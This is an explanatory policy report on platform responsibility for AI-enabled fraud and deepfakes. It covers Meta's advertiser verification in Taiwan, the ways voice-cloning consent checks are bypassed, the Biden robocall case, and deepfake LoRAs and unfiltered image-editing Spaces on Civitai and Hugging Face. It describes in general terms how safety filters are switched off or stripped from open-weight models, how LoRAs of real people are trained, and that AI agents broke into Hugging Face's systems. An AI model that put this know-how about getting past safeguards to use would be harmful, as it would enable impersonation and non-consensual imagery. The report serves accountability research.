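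Actual fines have been small. The largest was NT$15 million, or about $513,000, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues*. Fines in 2025 totaled around $590,000, less than 0.2% of what Meta had been earning each year from rule-breaking advertisements in Taiwan.

The official results look impressive. The table combines weekly counts from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) with a result from Meta's own tests.

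| What somebody measured | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam advertisements the ministry found in a week | 77,484 (2024 peak) | 388 (June 2026 average) | 99.5% |
| Impersonation advertisements the ministry found in a week | 38,139 (2024 peak) | 670 (June 2026 average) | 98.2% |
| Immediate effect of verification in Meta's tests | – | – | up to 29% |

The ministry's arithmetic is right, but it compared the worst week of 2024 with an average month, which makes the result look better. The ministry also counted only the ads its scanner found. In Japan, Meta had searched its Ad Library for the terms that regulators used and deleted the scams that came up, so official searches understated the number of scams on Facebook. Reuters does not report that Meta did this in Taiwan, and other figures suggest a real improvement. Reported losses from telephone and online fraud were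 71% lower in July 2026 than in August 2024, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026).

However, verification alone can't explain a fall of 98%. Taiwan had started scanning advertisements in December 2023 and opened a public reporting site in September 2024. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry credited AI scanning for the drop in weekly fake celebrity advertisements from more than 30,000 to under 1,000. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, so a substantial share still came from verified advertisers. Stone's remark that verification is "not a silver bullet" was self-serving, but Meta's 29% figure supports it.

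Taiwan News reported in early 2025 that the police had complained of an "endless loop" in which Meta removed scams only after they had pointed them out.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

A fraudster can target several countries with one advertisement. If Meta blocks it in Taiwan because the advertiser is unverified, Meta's software automatically shows it more often in the others. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Interaksyon, describes a March 2025 Meta document that noted that the revenue was "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move there too.

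The formula from the first section can show how much this matters. Suppose there are 1,000 appearances of scam advertisements meant for Taiwan, all of which are subject to the check (s = 1). At Meta's highest figure for the share it blocks (b = 0.29), verification stops 290 of them. The documents don't give a figure for displacement, but if 70% of the blocked appearances move to other countries (d = 0.7), 203 turn up elsewhere and only 87 disappear. Appearances in Taiwan then fall by 29%, while the worldwide total from these 1,000 falls by only 8.7%.

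Meta could reduce this displacement more easily than any government. If an advertiser fails or refuses verification in Taiwan, Meta could block the same advertisement everywhere until the advertiser passes. Meta would lose the revenue it recovered by rerouting such advertisements, which may be why it hasn't announced such a rule. Meta's staff wrote that verification had to be "enforced globally" or it would only relocate the harm.

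Scammers in Taiwan also moved from advertisements to unpaid posts, fake shopping pages and private messages. Losses from scams using online posts and shopping pages rose by 733%, but overall losses, which include these scams, still fell by 71%. If both figures cover the same period, these scams caused at most 3.5% of losses at the start, since otherwise they alone would now exceed the reduced total. The 71% figure leaves out people in other countries who saw the rerouted advertisements.

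Advertiser verification can't stop scams that spread through unpaid posts. *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* (Bell, 2026) traced fake promotions by the YouTube star MrBeast on Meta's Threads to a large cryptocurrency scam network. Meta suspended more than 7,900 Threads users in Taiwan over shopping scams between June and August 2026. Unpaid scams are probably harder to stop than paid ones, because a free account is easier to replace than a verified advertiser account.

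### Who bears the loss

Most of these laws can punish a platform, but few make it repay the person who lost money.

| Place | What the platform must do | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Verify advertisers and remove reported scams within 24 hours | The victim, or the platform and scammer jointly if the platform ignored its duties |
| Singapore | Follow police directives against impersonation scams | The victim |
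| Australia | Take reasonable steps against scams, once the government has designated the sector | The victim, unless a bank, telecoms company or platform broke its duties |
| European Union | Reduce scam risks; under the new payment rules, repay banks in some cases | The victim or the bank, and sometimes the platform |
| United Kingdom | Prevent fraudulent advertising, if the service is on the regulator's list | Banks, for many domestic transfers |

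In September 2025, Singapore's police issued a directive under the Online Criminal Harms Act requiring Meta to act against Facebook scams that impersonate senior officials, or face a fine of up to S$1 million. After Reuters asked about Meta's documents, the government said it would broaden its verification measures, some of which require face matching. Any fine goes to the state. Singapore makes banks and telecoms companies cover certain phishing losses, but the scheme doesn't require platforms to contribute, and it doesn't cover victims who authorised payments to fake investments.

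Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, comes closer to compensating victims. Fines can exceed A$50 million, and a victim can claim from any regulated company whose failure contributed to the loss. The victim still has to show that the company failed, which will be difficult when Meta holds the evidence.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements, including those with AI-made public figures. It suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or more than $12 billion. Meta had internally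 forecast penalties of up to $1 billion.

Under the payment services rules that European negotiators agreed in November 2025, a bank that has refunded a customer can recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. This may help fewer victims of fake celebrities than it seems, because the main right to a refund is for people tricked by someone posing as their bank. A person who willingly sends money to "Jensen Huang's fund" would generally need to show that the bank's own fraud checks fell short. If the bank doesn't have to refund the customer, it can't use this rule to recover money from Meta.

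Britain has done more to protect victims than to put pressure on platforms. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, and the platform that sold the advertisement pays nothing. The refund doesn't cover someone who first moves money to their own cryptocurrency account, a common step in investment scams. The Online Safety Act of 2023 includes a duty to prevent fraudulent advertising, but it applies only to large services that the regulator, Ofcom, has put on a register. Ofcom missed its original July 2025 date for publishing that register.

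American victims mostly have to sue. Three people sued Meta in September 2026 after losing money to cryptocurrency schemes advertised on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). Meta will probably rely on Section 230.

Liability for losses would probably change Meta's behaviour more than occasional fines. Meta calculated that European and British rules making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is close to its worst-case estimate of the cost of verifying every advertiser in the world, so refusing to verify would no longer be clearly cheaper. But a platform facing such bills might also reject small, honest advertisers. Taiwan gives platforms a clear duty and makes them liable if they ignore it, which seems better than making them insure every victim.

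### How much AI matters

Verifying advertisers catches scammers whether they generated the video with AI, hired an actor or edited a real interview. Most of the removed advertisements in the Taiwanese police figures used a well-known person's picture, and scammers can do this without AI by adding an invented quotation to a real photograph. A rule against AI-made advertisements would therefore miss many scams, while also restricting many honest businesses. Taiwan requires advertisers to disclose deepfaked likenesses, but fraudsters have no reason to comply.

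AI matters more to the scale of scam advertising. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that fraudsters use it to mass-produce content while rotating accounts. AI can also weaken advertiser verification. Consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers were using it to forge identity documents. A platform that accepts scanned documents is more exposed to forgeries than one that checks a bank account or a government register.

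When Horwitz submitted his test advertisement, Meta's own tools suggested ten new versions, with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and AI-generated people of different ethnicities. He declined them, partly because some of the claims were false.

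## Voice-cloning tools

A scam advertisement that fakes a celebrity usually needs a convincing voice as well as a face, but a phone scammer needs only the voice, which software can copy from a short recording.

Developers train a voice-cloning model on many hours of speech from a large number of people, so that it learns how voices differ and how written text sounds when read aloud. When a user supplies a recording of a new person, for example a clip from that person's TikTok account, the software typically converts it into numbers that describe features such as pitch, tone and accent. The model then generates speech from whatever the user types, in a voice that matches those numbers. Because the model has already learned general patterns of speech, it doesn't have to be retrained for each person, and a few seconds of audio can be enough, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools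 aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025).

Most of the obvious uses are lawful. Narrators use cloned voices for audiobooks, and audio editors can fix a misread word without calling the speaker back to the studio. Apple has built a voice-cloning feature called Personal Voice into the iPhone for people at risk of losing their speech. A store rule against all voice cloning would therefore ban something Apple itself offers. Abuse usually means that the speaker didn't agree to the clone or that somebody uses it to deceive, and neither is audible in the recording.

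### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports tested whether six voice-cloning products checked for the speaker's consent. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. Its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

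| Product | What the user had to do | How a user could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | Tick a box, or make a similar statement, claiming the right to clone the voice | Lie |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice in real time | Play an old recording from a computer |
| Descript | Record the speaker reading a consent statement | Fake the statement with another cloning service |

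Press accounts disagree about how easily users can get around Descript's consent statement. NBC Miami described it as difficult to falsify except by using another service, while IT Brew (2025) reported that Consumer Reports thought users could easily bypass it. The second account seems closer to the truth, because four of Descript's competitors would clone a voice for anyone who ticked a box. A good consent check at Descript alone therefore does little to prevent misuse.

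Most of the companies also knew very little about their customers. Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address to open an account. If someone used one of these products for fraud, the company might have nothing useful to give the police.

The test shows what the products allowed, but doesn't measure how often people abused them or how many listeners the clones would have fooled. Nobody seems to have repeated it, so it is unclear whether the four companies have become stricter. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) asked the Federal Trade Commission to finalise a rule against impersonating individuals and to hold companies accountable when they knowingly facilitate fraud. According to the petition, Americans lost nearly $3 billion to impostor scams in 2023, but most of those scams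 presumably did not involve cloned voices.

### What the app stores prohibit

Google restricts how people use cloned voices, but apparently not cloning itself. Its developer guidance lists "voice or video recordings of real-life individuals that facilitate scams" as an example of banned AI content. Google Play also bars apps that help users mislead others, even if the apps are described as "pranks."

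Apple seems to have no rule about voice cloning either. The February 2026 version of the *App Review Guidelines* bans false information and trick features, and rejects apps for anonymous or prank calls. The June changes listed in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) did not mention voices, and the October changes dealt with intimate images and hidden features. Apple could perhaps apply its privacy rules, which forbid apps to use "someone's personal data" without permission. A voice recording is arguably personal data, though Apple presumably wrote that rule for the app's own users.

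There is no public sign that either store has removed an app for cloning voices without consent. They may have done so without announcing it, since neither explains most of its removals, but no known pattern resembles the repeated removals of nudify apps.

One reason is that a reviewer can recognise an intimate deepfake. The stores ban most nudity, so a tester who uploads a clothed photograph and gets back a nude has found a violation without asking whether anyone consented. The same kind of test on a voice-cloning tool might produce only a sentence about the weather, which shows nothing wrong. The stores have also faced much less pressure over voices. The Tech Transparency Project's audits and San Francisco's letters concerned sexual images. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026), which described Google's work on harmful AI apps in August 2026, also focused on intimate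 images.

A store could still write a workable rule by testing how an app checks consent instead of what the app produces. A reviewer would upload a recording of a colleague and see whether the app cloned the voice after asking for no more than a ticked box. Four of the six products in the Consumer Reports test would have failed within minutes. The rule would inconvenience some honest users, such as a family that wants to recreate a dead relative's voice. All six products also have websites, which the rule would not cover. It would probably stop some casual misuse but little organised fraud.

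### The robocall that imitated President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, reconstructed how it happened.

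1. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script that included "malarkey," a favourite word of Biden's. He emailed it on Saturday morning to an acquaintance, whom New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) identified as Paul Carpenter, a street magician.
2. The acquaintance used ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. He received $150.
3. Kramer sent the recording to a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, and told it to display the telephone number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was running a campaign *for* Biden.
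4. Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls on Sunday. The last went out at 7:12 p.m., about an hour after Kramer's planned start.

Investigators traced the recording and the calls separately. Pindrop, an audio analysis company, concluded that the voice came from ElevenLabs. Bloomberg reported within a week of the calls that ElevenLabs had banned the account responsible, but the ban came too late to help the voters. An industry group that traces illegal calls found that Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to handle some of the calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corp., whose records led to Voice Broadcasting and then to Kramer.

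The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 per call, for displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm. The offence did not depend on the voice, so the FCC could have fined him the same amount if a human impressionist had recorded the message. Kramer said he meant the calls as a warning about AI. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025, according to the Associated Press.

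Lingo's part in the case is more useful for identifying a possible gatekeeper. American carriers attach ratings to calls that tell other carriers how far they can trust the number displayed. Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating, which made other companies less likely to detect the false number, according to the FCC. The regulator proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled for $1 million. Lingo had earlier told Fortune (2024) that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed the rules.

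On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which generally requires a caller to have consent before using an artificial or recorded voice. But the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking that law (Inside Global Tech, 2024). It based both cases on the caller ID rules.

No app store, search engine or social platform had a chance to stop these calls. The recording went from a website to an email to a telephone network, so the carriers were the last companies that could have blocked it. Lingo could have checked whether its customer had the right to use the number, even though carriers don't listen to their customers' calls and so could not have checked the voice. Platforms can similarly verify an advertiser without judging the advertisement.

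That check works best against mass calling. A fraudster who imitates a grandson in trouble can call the grandmother once from a cheap prepaid phone, so there is no false number to detect. Tracing the call may help the police later, but she may have sent the money by then.

### Cloned voices in posts

A platform that hosts a recording can at least examine it. Since 2024, YouTube has let people request the removal of AI-made videos that imitate their face or voice. In October 2025 it gave creators a tool that looks for videos copying their likeness, but the tool initially searched for faces. Face matching, which Meta also uses, would miss a cloned voice played over images of someone else.

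Searching for voices is possible, but deciding what to remove is harder because many people sound alike, impressionists imitate politicians legally, and a match does not show whether the speaker consented. Platforms will therefore probably continue to depend on complaints. They have little legal reason in the United States to answer complaints about cloned voices quickly without a removal duty like the Take It Down Act's.

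### What the NO FAKES Act would require

Congress has considered extending that kind of duty to voices. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a federal right to control "digital replicas", or highly realistic computer-made copies, of their voice or appearance. Anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica available to the public could be sued.

The bill would require platforms that host users' posts to remove a replica as soon as practical after receiving a valid notice, and to remove later uploads that match the replica's digital fingerprint. This goes somewhat beyond the Take It Down Act, which does not clearly cover future uploads. But under the bill's definition, a fingerprint must be "effectively certain" not to match different material, so a fraudster could avoid a match by generating a new recording.

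App stores, search engines and advertising systems could use the same notice procedure if they registered an agent with the Copyright Office. A store that didn't register would still be liable if it knew about an illegal tool and failed to remove it. Either way, the store could wait for a complaint and would not have to test apps itself. Using a filter would not by itself prove that a company knew about a violation, so the bill avoids the mistake of the 1995 Prodigy ruling, which punished a company for looking for problems.

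The bill is much gentler on toolmakers. It covers a product if one of these is true:

- Its maker primarily designed it to copy "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation.
- It has little other commercial purpose.
- Its maker promotes it for that use.

The bill would cover an app sold as an unauthorised Taylor Swift voice generator. It probably wouldn't cover a general tool that clones whatever voice the user uploads, even if the tool's only safeguard were a ticked box. So the bill might let Biden sue Kramer, whose calls went to thousands of people, but it probably wouldn't make ElevenLabs liable for supplying the software. It probably wouldn't cover a scam call to one grandmother either, because the call is hardly public.

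The bill has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody, but a platform would have a financial reason not to check closely whether a post qualifies. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, damages would be capped at $25,000 per work for platforms that follow the removal rules and could reach $750,000 for those that don't. The coalition, which represents the adult entertainment industry, also objects that a user who disputes a removal would need a notarised physical signature. This is a demanding requirement, although the Take It Down Act gives users no appeal at all.

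The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026). On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, a co-sponsor, tried to pass it without a formal vote, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected that it might cover satire or the AI videos President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Given the bill's exceptions, Cruz's worry is more plausible about what platforms would delete than about what the text prohibits. The bill had apparently not passed the Senate by early December.

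### Voice models that anyone can download

The consent checks in the Consumer Reports test don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight voice model at home. Resemble AI, one of the six companies tested, released such a model, Chatterbox, in May 2025. In a listening test the company arranged, about 64% of evaluators preferred Chatterbox to ElevenLabs. Resemble AI had an obvious interest in that result, and listeners may prefer a voice that isn't an accurate copy. Still, free models were evidently close to the paid services by then. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, released in January 2026, can clone a voice from about three seconds of audio, according to its developers.

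Developers can't reliably withdraw these models after releasing them. Microsoft removed the code for its VibeVoice speech model in September 2025 after finding that people had used the model in ways the company hadn't intended, but others had already copied it.

Safeguards on websites still have some value. Kramer paid a magician to make his recording, and the magician used a commercial website. A requirement to prove Biden's consent would at least have forced them to find another tool, and many would-be impostors know less about AI than the magician did. But as free models improve, determined fraudsters can get past that obstacle more easily each year. Lingo's check on the caller's number would have worked equally well whichever model produced the voice.

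## Open-weight models on Civitai and Hugging Face

Like the open-weight voice models, Stable Diffusion and Flux can run on a home computer. They work there without an internet connection, so no company sees what the user types or what the model produces.

The user can also remove a model's filters. Stable Diffusion has a built-in safety checker that examines each finished picture and blocks it if it is sexually explicit. Someone who runs the model on a home computer can switch the checker off, but a customer who uses it on a company's server can't.

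Users can also teach an image model a particular person's face with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file. Without one, a general model can draw a convincing woman, but usually not a specific woman unless she is famous. An image model consists largely of big tables of numbers, and retraining all of them takes a lot of computing power. The LoRA method leaves the original tables unchanged. To adjust the effect of one, it trains two much thinner tables, and the software adds their product to the original table. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers, while two thin tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 contain 16,000 in total, less than 2% as many.

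A LoRA takes little data or computing power to train and is easy to copy. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many people had trained LoRAs of a person on as few as 20 pictures, and that a good home computer was enough. Many people have posted more than 20 pictures of themselves.

### Who runs the model

The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it, but other companies may still have some control, depending on whose computer the model runs on.

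| Where the model runs | Who can still refuse or stop it |
|---|---|
| A seller's server, behind an app or website | App stores, search engines, advertising systems, payment companies and the seller's hosting company |
| The user's own computer | The model hub and search engines, until the user has the files |
| A hub's servers | The hub, at every request, and search engines that lead to it |

A seller can use an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but still needs customers who can find the service and pay for it. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that nudify services still use mainstream platforms to reach customers and collect payment. Apple can remove a nudify app just as easily whether it runs on Stable Diffusion or a closed model, so open weights weaken enforcement against sellers much less than people tend to assume.

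Open-weight models weaken platform enforcement most against people who run them at home. The hub can refuse to supply the files, but it can't control how people use them once they have been downloaded. Only the platform where someone posts a picture can then act, and if they keep the picture to themselves, no platform can.

Hugging Face also lets people use models without downloading them, through Spaces, which are small web apps that members build and anyone can use free in a browser. A Space works as well as a nudify app for someone who needs a ready-made interface. But Hugging Face has far more control over a Space than over a downloaded model, because it can turn off a Space for everyone at once.

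### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute set out to count the downloadable models made to depict real people. They started with Civitai and collected the records of every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity." An initial check showed that almost all of these models were made to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually the one in the file's name.

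"Deepfakes on Demand" identified 34,439 deepfake models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five were tagged as LoRAs. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the image model Flux was released, and were still growing in December, when almost 2,400 new models were added.

The tag covered many people who are not celebrities in any ordinary sense. More than 1,000 of the models had Instagram tags, and at least one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

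To check these results, the researchers took a second sample of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face and labelled each by hand from its name and description. About 2,080 of them depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face hosted 197.

The study is strong evidence of how easily people could get these files, but weaker evidence of what they did with them. For ethical reasons the researchers made no pictures, so they had to judge each model's purpose from what its uploader wrote. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude." Those figures probably understate how many models were meant for sexual pictures, because Civitai banned such pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason to be discreet. The download total, about 430 per model,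 doesn't show how many pictures people made, and neither did the totals in the app audits.

The uploads were also concentrated, which should have made enforcement easier for Civitai. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, 1,397 had uploaded just one. The other half had uploaded about 96% of the files, including one person who had uploaded 975. Closing a few hundred accounts could have removed a large part of the supply, and it would have discouraged the most active uploaders.

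### Civitai's ban and the archive on Hugging Face

Civitai's rules prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context," but this applied only to images on the site, not to what a model could generate after being downloaded. An uploader could stay within the rules by offering a LoRA of an actress with a modest portrait as the example. Developers of dual-use apps can comply with a ban on suggestive marketing in much the same way.

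In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people altogether. It relies on these companies to process users' purchases of its virtual currency, Buzz. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models, based on a count by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. That is fairly consistent with the Oxford figure, which would have grown to about 46,000 after another five months of uploads at December's rate.

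This was probably the largest single removal of deepfake tools by any gatekeeper, and the payment companies behind it did not need to examine any models. Their pressure worked because Civitai could not easily operate without them. But a total ban also removes harmless models. The deleted files included two of Vladimir Putin, which somebody might want for satire. Few of the models depicted men, let alone presidents, so this loss seems small, but it is odd for a payment company to set the limits of political satire.

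Civitai gave uploaders some time before deleting the models, and during that time its users made copies. Hundreds of people joined a Discord channel to save the models and move them to Hugging Face, some using software that uploaded the files in batches. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model," so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website matched the old names to the new addresses.

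So about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared within two months. The true share may be higher, because the reporter could find only copies that the archive's website listed. Still, the archive was much less convenient than Civitai had been, because newcomers had to know it existed and no longer came across the models while browsing. That must have put off some casual users, though nobody seems to have published download numbers for the copies.

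Hugging Face could have found many of the copies itself. Civitai gives each file a fingerprint, and the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models included those fingerprints. Hugging Face could have compared them with the fingerprints of its own files. This check would have caught exact copies, even renamed ones, but it would have missed files that had been changed slightly, as StopNCII's does with videos.

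Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. It told Transformer, for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines," and invited the publication to report what it had found. Transformer sent a list of links, and Hugging Face removed some of the models.

A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) found that many others were still there. One user offered more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress, and the filenames showed they were meant for use with a pornographic model. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts, though some or all of their files had gone. A moderator could have identified the LoRAs from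 their filenames and removed them, so the difficulty of recognising renamed copies can't explain why they stayed up.

### Decoy image editors on Hugging Face

Newer image-editing models can work directly from a photograph of a particular woman, so a LoRA of her matters less. Hugging Face's Spaces make these models available to people who have never heard of a LoRA. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined these Spaces in three steps.

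They first looked for safeguards. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph.

They then tested the models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a single plain request to make her topless, with no attempt to trick it. Seven of the nine models complied.

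Finally, the researchers measured demand by putting their own image editors on Hugging Face and recording what people asked for. Every user got only an error message. The researchers kept no account names or internet addresses, and they did not advertise the editors as sexual. After a week they had 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An open-weight model from Google sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

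| Requests to the decoy editors | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the photo | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

About three in five of all requests therefore sought to undress or sexualise somebody in a photograph, and 95% of those people were women. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests. On Civitai, by contrast, the targets were mostly famous, presumably because somebody had to train a model of each person and wanted others to download it. An image editor doesn't need a separate model for each person, so people can use it on anyone whose picture they have. Some of the pictures may have been AI-generated, but the researchers could not tell how many.

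Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because the image editors they studied didn't invite sexual requests. The figure is probably lower than the share at a Space that openly offers undressing, but it may be higher than the share at a well-known company's demonstration, where many visitors come to try out a new model on a landscape. The error message could also have raised the figure, because somebody who wants a nude and gets an error may reword the request and try again, and the researchers removed only duplicates. Without account names, they couldn't count how many people made the 1,081 requests. Even half that share would be remarkable for a tool presented as an ordinary photo editor.

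Some posts on Hugging Face were also useful to people choosing a commercial service, and deleting such posts requires no technical skill. Bouchaud and Semenzin found some that compared nudify apps by price, by how well they preserved the victim's face and by how realistic the body looked.

### Hugging Face's response

WIRED broke the story on 28 July. Two days later, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to the letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged to WIRED a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools, and said it was working on this. The company had also said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether it had ever tried, and requested answers by 20 August.

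The company's technical argument has some merit. Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million Spaces, written by different people in different ways, and may have no single point at which it could inspect every request. But it could find out what a Space can do without reading every request. In a 5 August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will make intimate deepfakes, and said it had already found some that do. Daffalla and her colleagues tested face-swapping apps by hand on the same principle. Hugging Face could start by testing the few hundred most popular image editors and requiring a filter in any that fail.

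A hub could repeat the tests after each change more easily than Apple could, because the changed code is on the hub's own servers.

France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and the police service for reporting illegal content online, Pharos (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

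### How model hubs moderate

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains why moderation is harder for model hubs than for social platforms. A moderator can judge a post by looking at it. A model can contain content too, because it sometimes reproduces pictures or text from its training, but it is also a tool, and a moderator can't tell from the file what people will do with it.

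They set out three ways a hub could judge a tool, each of which resembles a standard of legal liability:

- **Intended use.** The hub reads the model's name and description, and removes it if the uploader meant it for abuse.
- **Actual misuse.** The hub acts when it learns that people are abusing a model, whatever the uploader intended.
- **Likely use.** The hub works out what a model could do and how much harm would follow, before anyone complains.

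Judging by intention takes the least work and would have caught the LoRAs of members of Congress, but it fails when an uploader calls the file "Test model." Judging by likely use would catch renamed copies and unfiltered image editors, but it requires testing them. Hugging Face has relied mostly on the first two approaches, and its record suggests that it applies even those rather casually.

Gorwa and Veale found that model hubs had developed four practices in response to demands for moderation. Some rely on licences that forbid certain uses, but these depend on someone enforcing them. Hubs can also restrict access to a model, screen content with software, or develop their policies in public with their users.

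Hugging Face's first big controversy shows how restricting access works. In 2022 a YouTuber, Yannic Kilcher, trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board and uploaded it. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed leaving the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it or deploy it with a click. Researchers could still have downloaded it, but using it for amusement would have taken more effort. Staff eventually blocked it completely.

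The company has since written a long policy, but its rule on real people is unclear. A 2023 version that Gorwa and Veale reproduce prohibited "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented." Hawkins and colleagues thought this covered every model of an identifiable person they had found on the site. 404 Media read the policy in July 2025 and found nothing that explicitly forbade such models. The wording may have changed, or the two may have read it differently.

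European law didn't settle the matter either. GitHub, a much larger site for sharing software, reported only 11 to 12 million monthly EU users in 2023, far too few for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties to apply. Gorwa and Veale note that a model reaches many people through a few developers, so a hub's user numbers understate its influence. The Act still requires smaller services, among other things, to enforce their own terms proportionately, which seems the most promising ground for El Haïry's complaint.

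Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, is partly right to present the European ban on nudify apps as missing tools hosted on a hub. The ban seems to cover a Space that edits photographs without safeguards, whether or not anyone calls it an app. But the Space's developer may be an anonymous hobbyist, and it is much less clear what the hub must do. A LoRA stored as a file on a server is an even harder case. Britain's ban on supplying nudification tools, which has since become law, could cover such files, but according to Transformer it had not taken effect by June 2026.

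### Whether hubs should be gatekeepers

There is a serious case for open release, which lets people adapt a model to their own work and run it without sending private material to a company. Artists, architects and teachers use image models released by others. Open models also help people who study abuse. Bouchaud and Semenzin used one to sort their requests so that the research team had to read fewer of them. People who can use open models are also less dependent on what the owners of closed models allow. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« La leçon pratique pour les défenseurs »*, the company had to give up on closed models during its investigation and switch to an open-weight one.

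Supporters of open release add that a missing filter doesn't prove a bad purpose. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, says that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine." Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host the modified models.

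These are good reasons not to ban open models or hold a hub responsible for everything people do with them, but they are a much weaker defence of what Hugging Face has left online. A LoRA that its uploader made to generate fake nudes of a judge has no research use that would justify offering it to everyone, and removing it would not affect legitimate users such as architects.

The stronger, practical objection is that copies survive every removal, as Civitai's ban showed, and a determined person can strip out a filter or train a LoRA at home. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts this about criminals but distinguishes what they can do for themselves from what a hub distributes worldwide. He was talking about models for hacking, but the argument applies even better to intimate deepfakes, since many of the people who want them lack technical expertise.

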